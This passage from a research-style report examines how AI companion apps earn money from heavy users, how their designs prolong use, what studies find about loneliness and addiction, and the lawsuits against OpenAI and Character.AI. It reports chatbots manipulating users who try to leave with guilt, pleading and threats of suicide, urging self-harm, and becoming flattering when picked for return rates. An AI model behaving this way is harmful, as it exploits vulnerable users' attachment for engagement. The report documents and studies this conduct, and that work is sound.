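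| Subscriber paying $10, no advertising | $9.85 | $8.20 | $2.80 |
| The same subscriber, on a model that costs 6 cents an hour | $9.70 | $6.40 | −$4.40 |
| Roulette player | $8 | $97 | $389 |

The only difference between the first two rows is the price of advertisements, but it turns the heaviest free user from the least profitable customer into the most profitable. Subscribers are most profitable when they hardly use the app, but at a cost of 3 cents an hour, a subscriber would have to chat for 333 hours a month, or about 11 hours a day, before the company lost money. With a more expensive model, the company would start losing money at half as many hours.

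Subscribers who talk all day may be less of a burden than they seem. Sacra reports that Character.AI handled more than a billion queries a day. If that rate still held in 2026, each query cost roughly 0.02 cents, and a subscriber who sent 300 messages a day would cost the company about $2 a month. Character.AI's bigger problem was probably its free users, who far outnumbered subscribers.

Advertising did not cover the cost of those users. In August 2026 it brought in about 36 cents for every dollar the company spent on computing in an average month that year. This comparison doesn't depend on how many hours people chatted. In July 2025 the figure was about 5 cents, because advertising had just begun and computing cost more. Sacra also reports that a technical improvement in January 2026 halved the cost of generating each piece of text. If advertising income keeps rising and computing keeps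 getting cheaper, an extra hour from a free user could become profitable, and the company would then have the same incentive as a casino.

The amounts would still be very different. In the table, the free user who chats for eight hours a day brings in at most $2.40 a month, while the roulette player loses $389. A gambling company can sustain itself on losses from a few thousand heavy losers, but a companion app funded by advertising would need millions of heavy users. In-app purchases could change this, because a user who spends $200 a month on virtual gifts brings in far more than advertising to one person could. There is no sign in the two companies' totals that such spending has become a large part of revenue.

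### Why a company may want use that loses money

A heavy free user who loses the company money this month may subscribe later. Suppose someone who uses a free app for 60 hours a month loses the company $1.20, while a subscriber with the same habits brings in $8.20 a month for ten months, or $82 in total. The company recovers that $1.20, on average, if the month of free use raises the user's chance of subscribing by about 1.5 percentage points (1.20 ÷ 82).

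That may be realistic for someone attached to a character, though only around 1% of Character.AI's users paid. The company had about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024, according to Rijo.

Keeping existing users also reduces what the company must spend on finding new ones. MiniMax spent $87.0 million on selling and distribution in 2024, nearly three times its total revenue. It cut this to $51.9 million in 2025, and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* explains that its apps were growing mainly through word of mouth. People who talk to a companion every day are more likely to stay, and perhaps to recommend it, than people who rarely use it.

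Conversations can also help a company improve its models. MiniMax told investors that its growing number of users "provides valuable feedback", which lets it improve its products quickly. In late 2025 it updated M2-her, the model behind Talkie and Xingye, and it says the model came first in a test of 100-turn conversations. Records of real conversations that long would plausibly help with such work. But this is a better reason to want many users than very heavy ones, because the company probably learns less from one person's thousandth hour than from a new user's first.

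Investors may also value a company by how much people use it. Character.AI was valued at $1 billion in 2023, when it had little revenue. Two years later its executives were discussing a new investment at a similar or higher valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. A billion dollars is about 30 times its annual revenue at the December 2025 rate. Anyone paying that much would be counting on growth, and two hours of use a day makes growth seem likely. Even in its bankruptcy papers, the company described its user base as "large and engaged".

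This reason disappears when investors lose patience. The winning bid for the app was about 3% of the 2023 valuation. Koebler argues that many AI companies have costs like Character.AI's, but that the largest have raised more money or, like Google and Meta, covered the costs with advertising revenue. A company with either source of money can afford to encourage unprofitable use for years. A gambling company's heavy users are profitable from the start.

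### Advertising inside conversations

Companions are attractive places to advertise because people return to them and stay. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, contrasts companions with general assistants, whose task ends once they answer a question. Character.AI sold its advertising space through several networks and in March 2026 agreed new revenue-sharing terms with a large advertising company.

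How much an app earns from heavy use through advertising depends on when advertisements appear and what triggers payment. HiWaifu plays a video advertisement whenever a user opens a chat, so it earns more if people open many chats, but not if they stay in one chat for hours. An app that showed an advertisement every ten minutes would earn more from long sessions. If advertisers pay only for clicks, the most valuable user may be someone who is easily persuaded, even if they use the app less than others.

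Companies could also choose advertisements based on a user's conversations. People tell companions about their insomnia, debts and divorces, and an advertiser would pay more to reach them at that moment. The company could then earn more without anybody chatting for longer. This danger would differ from the one in the gambling comparison, because the company would profit from what it knows about a user's troubles rather than from the time or money the user spends on the app. MiniMax calls its advertising "contextually relevant", but the context could be as simple as the type of app.

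The sale of Character.AI has made this worry more concrete. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, warned the bankruptcy judge that advertising technology companies and data brokers could exploit users' chats. Character.AI said in response to such concerns that it was not selling data to a data buyer, and that chat histories would move to the new owner so that users could keep them. The warning is about what a buyer could do, and is not evidence that anyone has done it. But the business is losing $8–9 million a month, so a new owner will be under pressure to earn more from each user, and the chats are among the few things it could use to do that.

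Characters could also recommend products during conversations. Users would find this harder to recognise as advertising than a banner, and those who trust a companion might be more easily persuaded by it. Neither company's revenue breakdown lists such recommendations separately. The issue matters well beyond companion apps because OpenAI also has plans for advertising.

### How concentrated are use and revenue?

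Most people who try a companion app do not keep using it, as one would expect of almost any free app. Character.AI has had about 163 million users, according to its court papers, which is nearly 14 times its 12 million monthly users. Talkie and Xingye had 147 million users in total by September 2025, counted by device, but averaged 20 million a month.

Less is known about the differences between regular users. Adams said only that use of Character.AI "varies widely" around the average of 120 minutes a day. That average could result from everybody chatting for about two hours, or from a tenth of users chatting for ten hours a day and the rest for 67 minutes. In the second case, that tenth would account for half of all the time and the Gini coefficient would be 0.40. The average may also be out of date. Character.AI began restricting under-18s' open-ended chats in October 2025 and later ended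 them, and Adams did not say whether the figure predates these changes.

MiniMax's totals do put a lower limit on revenue concentration. Talkie and Xingye gained 51 million new users in the first nine months of 2025, so at least that many people (or devices) used the apps in that time. The 1.39 million payers were at most 2.7% of them:

1.39 million ÷ 51 million = 2.7%

Their subscriptions and top-ups supplied 40% of revenue, not counting any advertisements they saw. This share can't be compared directly with British online gambling, where the top 1% of accounts supplied 37% of revenue and the top 5% supplied 67%. The gambling figures cover only people who had placed bets, while most of Talkie's users paid nothing and many may have opened it only once. Revenue from any free app that sells something will look concentrated by this measure, even if nobody spends much.

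Heavy users don't necessarily bring in the most revenue, since a person can chat all night for free and generate only a few cents from advertisements, while a subscriber can pay every month and rarely chat. To find out whether a company depends on its heavy users for revenue, researchers would need records that link each person's hours to the revenue they bring in. No AI companion company appears to have published a distribution of revenue by user, let alone one linked to hours or to harm.

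The totals are consistent with very different spending patterns. Talkie's paying users may all have spent about $5 each, or 1% of them, about 13,900 people, may have spent $200 each. In the second case, that 1% would account for 37% of all payments, and the other paying users would have spent an average of $3.47.

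## How AI companions prolong use, and what happens to heavy users

Several popular companion apps encourage people to stay longer and come back sooner. They reward users for opening the app each day, message them while they are away, and often send pleading or teasing replies when they say goodbye. Experiments show that some of these tactics prolong use, at least for a minute or two. Much less is known about how heavy use affects people. Trials lasting a few weeks have found small effects, both good and bad, but hardly any of them studied heavy users.

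### Rewards, levels and random draws

Rauh and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin started with a list of more than 130 apps. Among those that simulate relationships and let people customise their characters, they chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The five do not include Character.AI or Talkie.

In November 2025 a researcher followed a script in each app, signing up, trying the free features, buying virtual currency and a subscription, and finally cancelling. The researcher also reopened each app after 4 hours and after 25 hours to see what messages had arrived. The team then went through the recordings and marked every dark pattern, meaning any design that benefits the company at the user's expense, whether or not anybody intended it to. The last column adds up the other three:

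| App | Missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Other dark patterns | Total |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

These totals are a poor measure of how strongly an app keeps people using it, because many of the patterns are sales tactics. More than half of the skewed choices made one option more prominent, typically with a large "subscribe" button beside a small X. A button like that adds as much to the total as a feature that brings someone back every night.

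The AI companion apps Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky and Paradot also give them currency for switching on notifications. Linky then sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. All three apps also have levels that track the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy".

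All five apps sell virtual currency, which makes it harder to see what things cost and can leave people with change they can't spend elsewhere. If an app sells coins in packs of 500 and a gift costs 300, the buyer has 200 left over and a reason to return. Linky comes closest to gambling. Its users can spend currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity, and its game centre includes slot-machine games.

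Most of these rewards go to anyone who uses the app, whereas a gambling company's VIP scheme singles out the biggest spenders. Linky's leaderboards are more like a VIP scheme, because they rank people by how much they use its features. But the audit did not measure users' spending, and at Talkie, where figures exist, in-app credits made up only 5% of revenue.

The audit describes what a new user saw on one date. It cannot show what happens after months of use, or whether the rewards change anybody's behaviour. Ordinary marketing, such as a coffee shop's loyalty card, can also reward people for coming back. The annotators disagreed about 12% of the patterns in the "other" column, often over whether a pattern was ordinary marketing or manipulation.

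### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and more often in long conversations. An app can therefore often detect when somebody is about to leave.

The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six companion apps. In each chat, GPT-4o wrote four messages as if it were the user, and the researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance because it tried to make the user feel guilty. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness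 app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish.

How an app makes money doesn't fully explain this ranking. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Some possessive replies may come from the characters, many of which users write, or from a model imitating romantic fiction, rather than from an instruction to keep people talking. But companies still decide what to offer, and a companion can let users leave, as Flourish does.

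The researchers next tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the experiment, then send a goodbye and receive one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes:

| The chatbot's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|--|--|--|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
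| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Protests that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

After the chatbot hinted at "one more thing", people kept talking out of curiosity. Enjoyment did not explain any of the increases. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

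Even the most effective reply added only 82 seconds, which is small compared with the two hours a day that Character.AI's active users average. But these participants had only just started using the chatbot. Somebody who has talked to the same character for a year might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. A second experiment found no difference between people who had chatted for 5 minutes and people who had chatted for 15, but both periods are far shorter than a year.

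In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and imagined getting it from an app. The needy and controlling replies made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint of "one more thing" had neither effect. It was also the tactic that worked best, so a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have little reason to drop it.

### Trying to end the relationship

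Quitting a companion app can be harder than ending a conversation. When the Trinity researcher told each app's character they were going to unsubscribe, the Nomi character asked them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. The HiWaifu character was a little reproachful but walked away. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* reports that Character.AI's account deletion screen warned people in 2025 that they would lose "the love that we shared". This wording is stronger evidence of deliberate design than a chatbot's reply because it was part of the app itself.

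Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended. One woman had a possessive Character.AI boyfriend that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. When she tried to leave, it threatened to kill itself. She said this frightened her, although she knew it wasn't a real person.

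Another woman's companion would argue with her and then block her, and she had to win it back. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day, and she said arguments used them up quickly, so she had to pay to continue. Her account links the chatbot's behaviour directly to revenue, but doesn't show that the company planned the arguments.

General-purpose chatbots behaved similarly. A man who was tired of studying asked ChatGPT, which he used as a companion, how it was, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Not every reply discouraged people from leaving. When a Replika user said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed, then added that she would always have it until then.

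Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep people using them. Their interviews show how this feels to some users, but are weaker evidence of what the designers intended or how often it happens. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships with companions. Several participants valued these relationships, including one man who thought his was worth $40 because his companion seemed to understand what it was like to be autistic.

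### What the companies measure

Companies' internal targets would be better evidence of intent, and the most detailed account of them is about ChatGPT. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that it tracks how often people return, but said it did not judge success by how much time they spent.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries in the *New York Times*, investigated how changes to ChatGPT affected vulnerable users. According to a summary by The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates became the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In spring 2025 the company A/B tested several versions of an update to its GPT-4o model, giving them to different users and comparing what those users did. OpenAI favoured a version called "HH" because people came back more often. It released the update despite a warning from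 the team responsible for the model's tone, then withdrew it within days after users complained about its flattery.

This method can produce a clingy or flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one. If flattery brings back slightly more people, and the company keeps choosing whichever version brings back the most, its models will become more flattering with each round.

OpenAI has also gone against the wishes of its most attached users. It announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, although some people were devoted to it and found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of daily users, still used GPT-4o every day. Losing some of them would hardly change the company's return rates, so OpenAI had fairly little to lose by retiring the model.

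The filings described earlier show that companion companies have a motive to keep users engaged, but not that MiniMax or Character.AI chose a model because it kept people talking. The families and the attorney general suing over chatbots allege addictive design, but an allegation is weaker evidence than an internal document or a tested admission.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Claims about heavy users usually start from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). Participants used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

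Close to 1,000 people took part in a study of chatbot use, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI says ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*. According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), those who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Voice conversations were associated with better well-being when people used them briefly and worse well-being when they used them for long periods every day. But the MIT Media Lab reports that the more engaging voice did no more harm than the neutral voice or text, which is mild evidence against the idea that more appealing chatbots are necessarily more harmful.

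Alongside the trial, researchers analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,000 users. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that emotional conversations were uncommon overall and that a small number of people accounted for many of them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. That would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

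The link between heavy use and loneliness could arise in three ways. Long conversations may make people lonely by taking up time they would otherwise spend with friends. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Or something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may cause both.

Suppose 200 of an app's 1,000 users are lonely, and the app has no effect on anybody. Half of the lonely users chat heavily, compared with a tenth of the others:

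| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|--|--|--|--|
| Heavy users | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Light users | 100 | 720 | 12% |

A survey would find that heavy users were more than four times as likely to be lonely, even though the app had done them no harm.

Random assignment can rule out this explanation only for what the researchers assign. In the 2025 randomised trial, they assigned the type of voice and conversation, but participants decided how long to chat, so the findings about heavy users are correlations. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

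### What randomised trials have found

Other researchers have randomly assigned people to use a companion or do something else. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews several of these trials:

| People assigned to | Compared with | Loneliness |
|--|--|--|
| Talk to an AI companion | Watching YouTube or writing a journal | Fell more with the companion |
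| Use a wellness companion for six weeks (college students) | No companion | Fell more with the companion |
| Chat with a companion daily for 21 days | Playing word games | No overall difference |
| Text a chatbot daily | Texting a randomly chosen person | Fell more with the person |

De Freitas co-wrote the first two trials in the table. He also led the study of manipulative goodbyes, so he is hardly an uncritical supporter of these apps. In the first trial, a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger did. Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each conversation but did not become less lonely from day to day. The word-game trial had only 183 participants and could have missed a modest effect.

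However, Chen and Hiniker cite a recent randomised experiment, co-authored by George Loewenstein, which found that for some groups a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy from relationships with other people.

Researchers have also tested what happens when people stop using chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the sites. People who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person, and some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT. Their mood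 and general well-being did not change significantly.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial ended. This is good evidence that AI can make people slightly lonelier, even when they use it for practical tasks. But more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison.

The effect of stopping did not depend on how much time people normally spent with AI each day. If long hours caused the loneliness, one would expect the heaviest users to gain the most from stopping. People who had had their accounts longer did gain more, which suggests that habits built up over months may matter more than daily hours.

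This result does not apply directly to AI companions. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. All participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI in return for $40 a week, which somebody in love with a chatbot would probably have refused to do.

Small average effects can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a companion made 5% of its users lonelier by a full standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the average effect would be:

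0.05 × 1 = 0.05 standard deviations

Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3, six times as large. Most trials of this size would miss such a pattern unless researchers deliberately recruited the vulnerable group. None of these trials shows how years of heavy companion use affect people who chose it themselves.

### Following Character.AI users for a year

Long-term studies of actual companion users come closer to answering that question, though they lack random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start tended to still use them intensively. They were also more likely to still be using Character.AI, which 108 of the 439 had stopped using.

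This counts somewhat against Sotala's suggestion that heavy use is an infatuation that wears off. But the heaviest users could have cut their hours and still ranked above everyone else.

Use at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end. Zhang and colleagues instead found an indirect link. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two steps gives the size of the link:

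−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a tiny difference. The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same second survey, so they can't tell which came first. People may turn to a chatbot after losing touch with friends. The missing 63% of the original group may also include those who fared worst or best.

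Chat records show more directly how relying on a companion differs from being harmed by it. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They found at least one sign of overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging or leaving important judgements to the chatbot, in 63% of the conversations, but harm was visible in only 12 (10.5%).

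Harm often occurred alongside overreliance, but most conversations with signs of overreliance showed no harm. The true rate of harm could be higher, because a transcript shows a lost job or a sleepless night only if the user mentions it. It could also be lower among users in general, since people who donate their chats may be unusually attached to their companions.

### Is it addiction?

Some heavy users say they are addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* examined 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who said this about their own chatbot use. The title refers to the idea that a chatbot, like a genie, gives people exactly what they want with almost no effort. Where possible, the researchers sorted the accounts into three types: 125 involved escapist role-play, 86 involved attachment to a companion, and 13 involved endless questions and answers.

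The study used a list of six signs of behavioural addiction by Mark Griffiths, who also studies gambling. Of the 334 accounts, 197 described symptoms:

| Sign | Meaning | Share of the 197 accounts |
|--|--|--|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour | 55% |
| Conflict | It interferes with work, study or relationships | 32% |
| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails | 23% |
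| Withdrawal | The person feels bad when unable to do it | 19% |
| Mood modification | It produces a thrill or changes the person's mood | 14% |

The sixth sign, tolerance (needing more and more of something to get the same effect), was not among the symptoms the researchers counted.

These accounts show that some people feel unable to stop and say that their schoolwork or relationships suffer. They cannot show how common this is, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". They also cannot show what caused these problems. Twenty-two of the people who used chatbots for role-play described maladaptive daydreaming, meaning fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life, and at least one of them had begun doing this long before using a chatbot.

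*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a broader sample of 248,830 Reddit posts, extracting 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions and inferring signs of addiction from the text. Disruption to daily life was more often associated with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with romantic partners, which suggests that romance may not be what makes companions dangerous. But the researchers replaced tolerance with strong attachment to the chatbot in their list of signs, even though strong attachment is also common in happy marriages.

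The word-game trial gives some support to sceptics such as Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But participants had not chosen the companion for themselves. A typical person's reaction to one is also weak evidence about the minority most at risk, since most people who try a slot machine don't become addicted to it either.

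De Freitas attributes some of the same behaviour to attachment, arguing that people seek out companions for comfort and miss them when they are gone, much as they do with partners or pets. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. On this view, users' distress when a company changes their companion is grief, though an addiction researcher might call it withdrawal.

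Distress alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but failed attempts to stop are better evidence. One Reddit user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, had lost interest in old hobbies, and found that only chatting relieved the stress. This sounds more like a gambler who keeps going back than somebody who misses a friend. About a quarter of the accounts that mentioned symptoms described similar failures to cut down. The companies could find out how common this is, since they can see who deletes their profile or cancels a subscription and then returns. Some of those users may just have changed their minds, though.

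## How AI companies and lawmakers divide responsibility with users

Some people find it hard to stop using a chatbot, so it matters whether anyone else has a duty to step in. AI companies mostly respond publicly to reports of harm by pointing to their safeguards. OpenAI has also argued in court that a teenager who died had misused ChatGPT. American states began by requiring AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human, and California has since introduced limits.

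### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had isolated him from people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In its answer to the lawsuit, filed in November, OpenAI alleged "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" by Raine, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which require people to follow policies against using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", and said that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the company "tries to find fault in everyone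 else", according to Carrier Management (2025).

OpenAI's argument resembles what venue staff told the Australian gambler after her self-exclusion failed, that staying out was still her responsibility. But a court filing is weaker evidence than an advertising campaign that a company presents harm as the user's responsibility. Defendants have to answer specific allegations, and their lawyers usually list every defence that might apply because they may lose the right to raise one later. Brewers and bookmakers paid to show their slogans to millions of people, whereas OpenAI did not publicise its filing.

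OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), instead expresses sympathy and doesn't mention misuse or the terms of use. It says the company's answer to the lawsuit includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". This also draws attention to the user, but to his situation rather than his choices, so it only partly counts as responsibility framing.

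"Unforeseeable" may be the most important word in the plea, because American courts generally accept misuse as a full defence in product cases only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's policies mention suicide and self-harm, which suggests that the company foresaw that people might use ChatGPT this way.

OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This is a better defence than the terms of use because it concerns what the product did. But it also raises the question of why the conversations continued after the system had picked up signs of danger so many times.

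### Character.AI and the free speech defence

Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in 2024 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). The company argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce, a defence that did not blame the user. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the family's claims proceed.

The court also treated the companion as a product, so the family could sue under product liability law. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, explains this in TechRadar's *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*. She suggests that courts may eventually have to decide whether emotional dependency and manipulation are defects, like a faulty brake, or unfortunate side effects. A company facing such a claim has to defend its design, and pointing to the user's behaviour may not be enough.

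Another possible defence is Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, according to The Next Web (2026).

Character.AI and Google settled with Setzer's mother in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible for his death. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired its founders, but says it played no part in developing Character.AI's products.

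### What the states allege

Kentucky sued Character.AI in the same month as the settlement, in a complaint with many details blacked out. The state's attorney general filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, which Horwitz (2026) describes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The state alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users, at least some of them children, to starve or injure themselves, and that Character.AI designed its products to put engagement ahead of children's well-being.

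The complaint cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive and urged suicide. If the email is genuine, Character.AI had at least one direct warning. But it is unclear how the chats in the complaint came about, so they cannot show how often ordinary users received such replies.

OpenAI faces more of these suits. Florida sued in June 2026, seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Eight more states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued in their own courts on 14 October. California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

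The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They want courts to order penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona also alleges the chatbot sometimes discouraged children from telling their parents or friends what they had told it. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

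These eight suits rely on consumer protection law, which makes them harder for defenders of informed choice to dismiss. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. If the states are right, users lacked the accurate information they need, under the Reno Model, before they can take responsibility for their choices.

OpenAI responded by listing "parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Gambling and alcohol companies have also cited their voluntary programmes when facing regulation. However, the last item on OpenAI's list changes how ChatGPT responds to teenagers and requires no action by the user.

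### Reminders, parental controls and education

OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, shortly before the Raine family sued. During a long session, ChatGPT may display "You've been chatting for a while — is this a good time for a break?", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. The user can press one button to keep chatting or another to say the reminder was helpful, Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Introduces Break Prompts for Better Focus* reports. OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the reminders "so they feel natural and helpful", according to 9to5Mac.

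The wording is gentler than "gamble responsibly" and doesn't suggest anybody has done something wrong. But it leaves everything to the user, and "a while" is vague. In the gambling trials, messages about a player's own losses worked better than generic warnings, so a reminder that a user has chatted for three hours today and 19 hours this week might work better too.

Anthropic is testing a feature that shows people when they use its chatbot Claude most and what they spend the time on, over periods of up to 12 months, according to 9to5Mac. Unlike ChatGPT's reminder, the feature gives people information about their own use, but it does not interrupt a conversation as the reminder does.

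OpenAI gave families some of the responsibility when it introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT, and they receive an alert if the system detects that the teenager may be in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar alerts.

An alert could bring help, which a slogan cannot. But it works only if somebody responds, and the loneliest users may have nobody to name as a contact. Relatives could also feel that they had failed if an alert arrived too late, much as gamblers' relatives felt responsible for losses they couldn't prevent.

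Education about AI also relies on the user's judgement, and it has supporters outside the industry. Gordon-Tapiero wants courts to hold companies liable for harmful design, but she calls education "the most important tool we have". She argues that companies will change their products if enough people refuse harmful ones. This is more demanding than telling individuals to be careful, because many people have to act together.

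Brief messages can affect what people believe about chatbots. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which short videos presenting chatbots as companions made people more likely to believe that the systems had emotional and cognitive capacities. The videos also somewhat affected how much people relied on a chatbot.

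This is encouraging for teachers, but the videos shifted people's beliefs in the same direction that a companion company's advertising would. A company that paid for AI literacy lessons while advertising its chatbot as a friend could undo what the lessons taught. To judge a company-backed campaign, researchers would need to compare it with the company's ordinary marketing, as they did with gambling companies' safer gambling advertisements.

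### What companies changed, and what it cost them

The clearest evidence against the gambling comparison is that AI companies have sometimes restricted or changed their products instead of just advising users. The order of events suggests what may have prompted each change, though it cannot prove it:

| Change | What happened shortly before | Known cost to the company |
|--|--|--|
| OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o (spring 2025) | Users complained | It gave up a version that brought people back more often |
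| OpenAI added parental controls (September 2025) | The Raine family sued | Not published |
| Character.AI restricted and later ended open-ended chats for under-18s (from October 2025) | A family sued over a death, and several states investigated | Not published |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards (August 2026) | Florida sued | Not published |

Character.AI's change was the most drastic because it took its main product away from all minors. It was similar to a bookmaker closing the accounts of everyone under 25, except that Character.AI arguably should never have served minors.

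Character.AI's finances don't show an obvious loss. Its monthly revenue nearly doubled between December 2025 and August 2026, although much of the growth came from new advertising. Teenagers may have brought in little money, since many can't easily pay for a subscription. But the company may have lost a lot of users. An earlier estimate put its monthly users at roughly 20 million, compared with about 12 million in its bankruptcy papers. Users may have been counted differently in the two figures, and people leave apps for many reasons.

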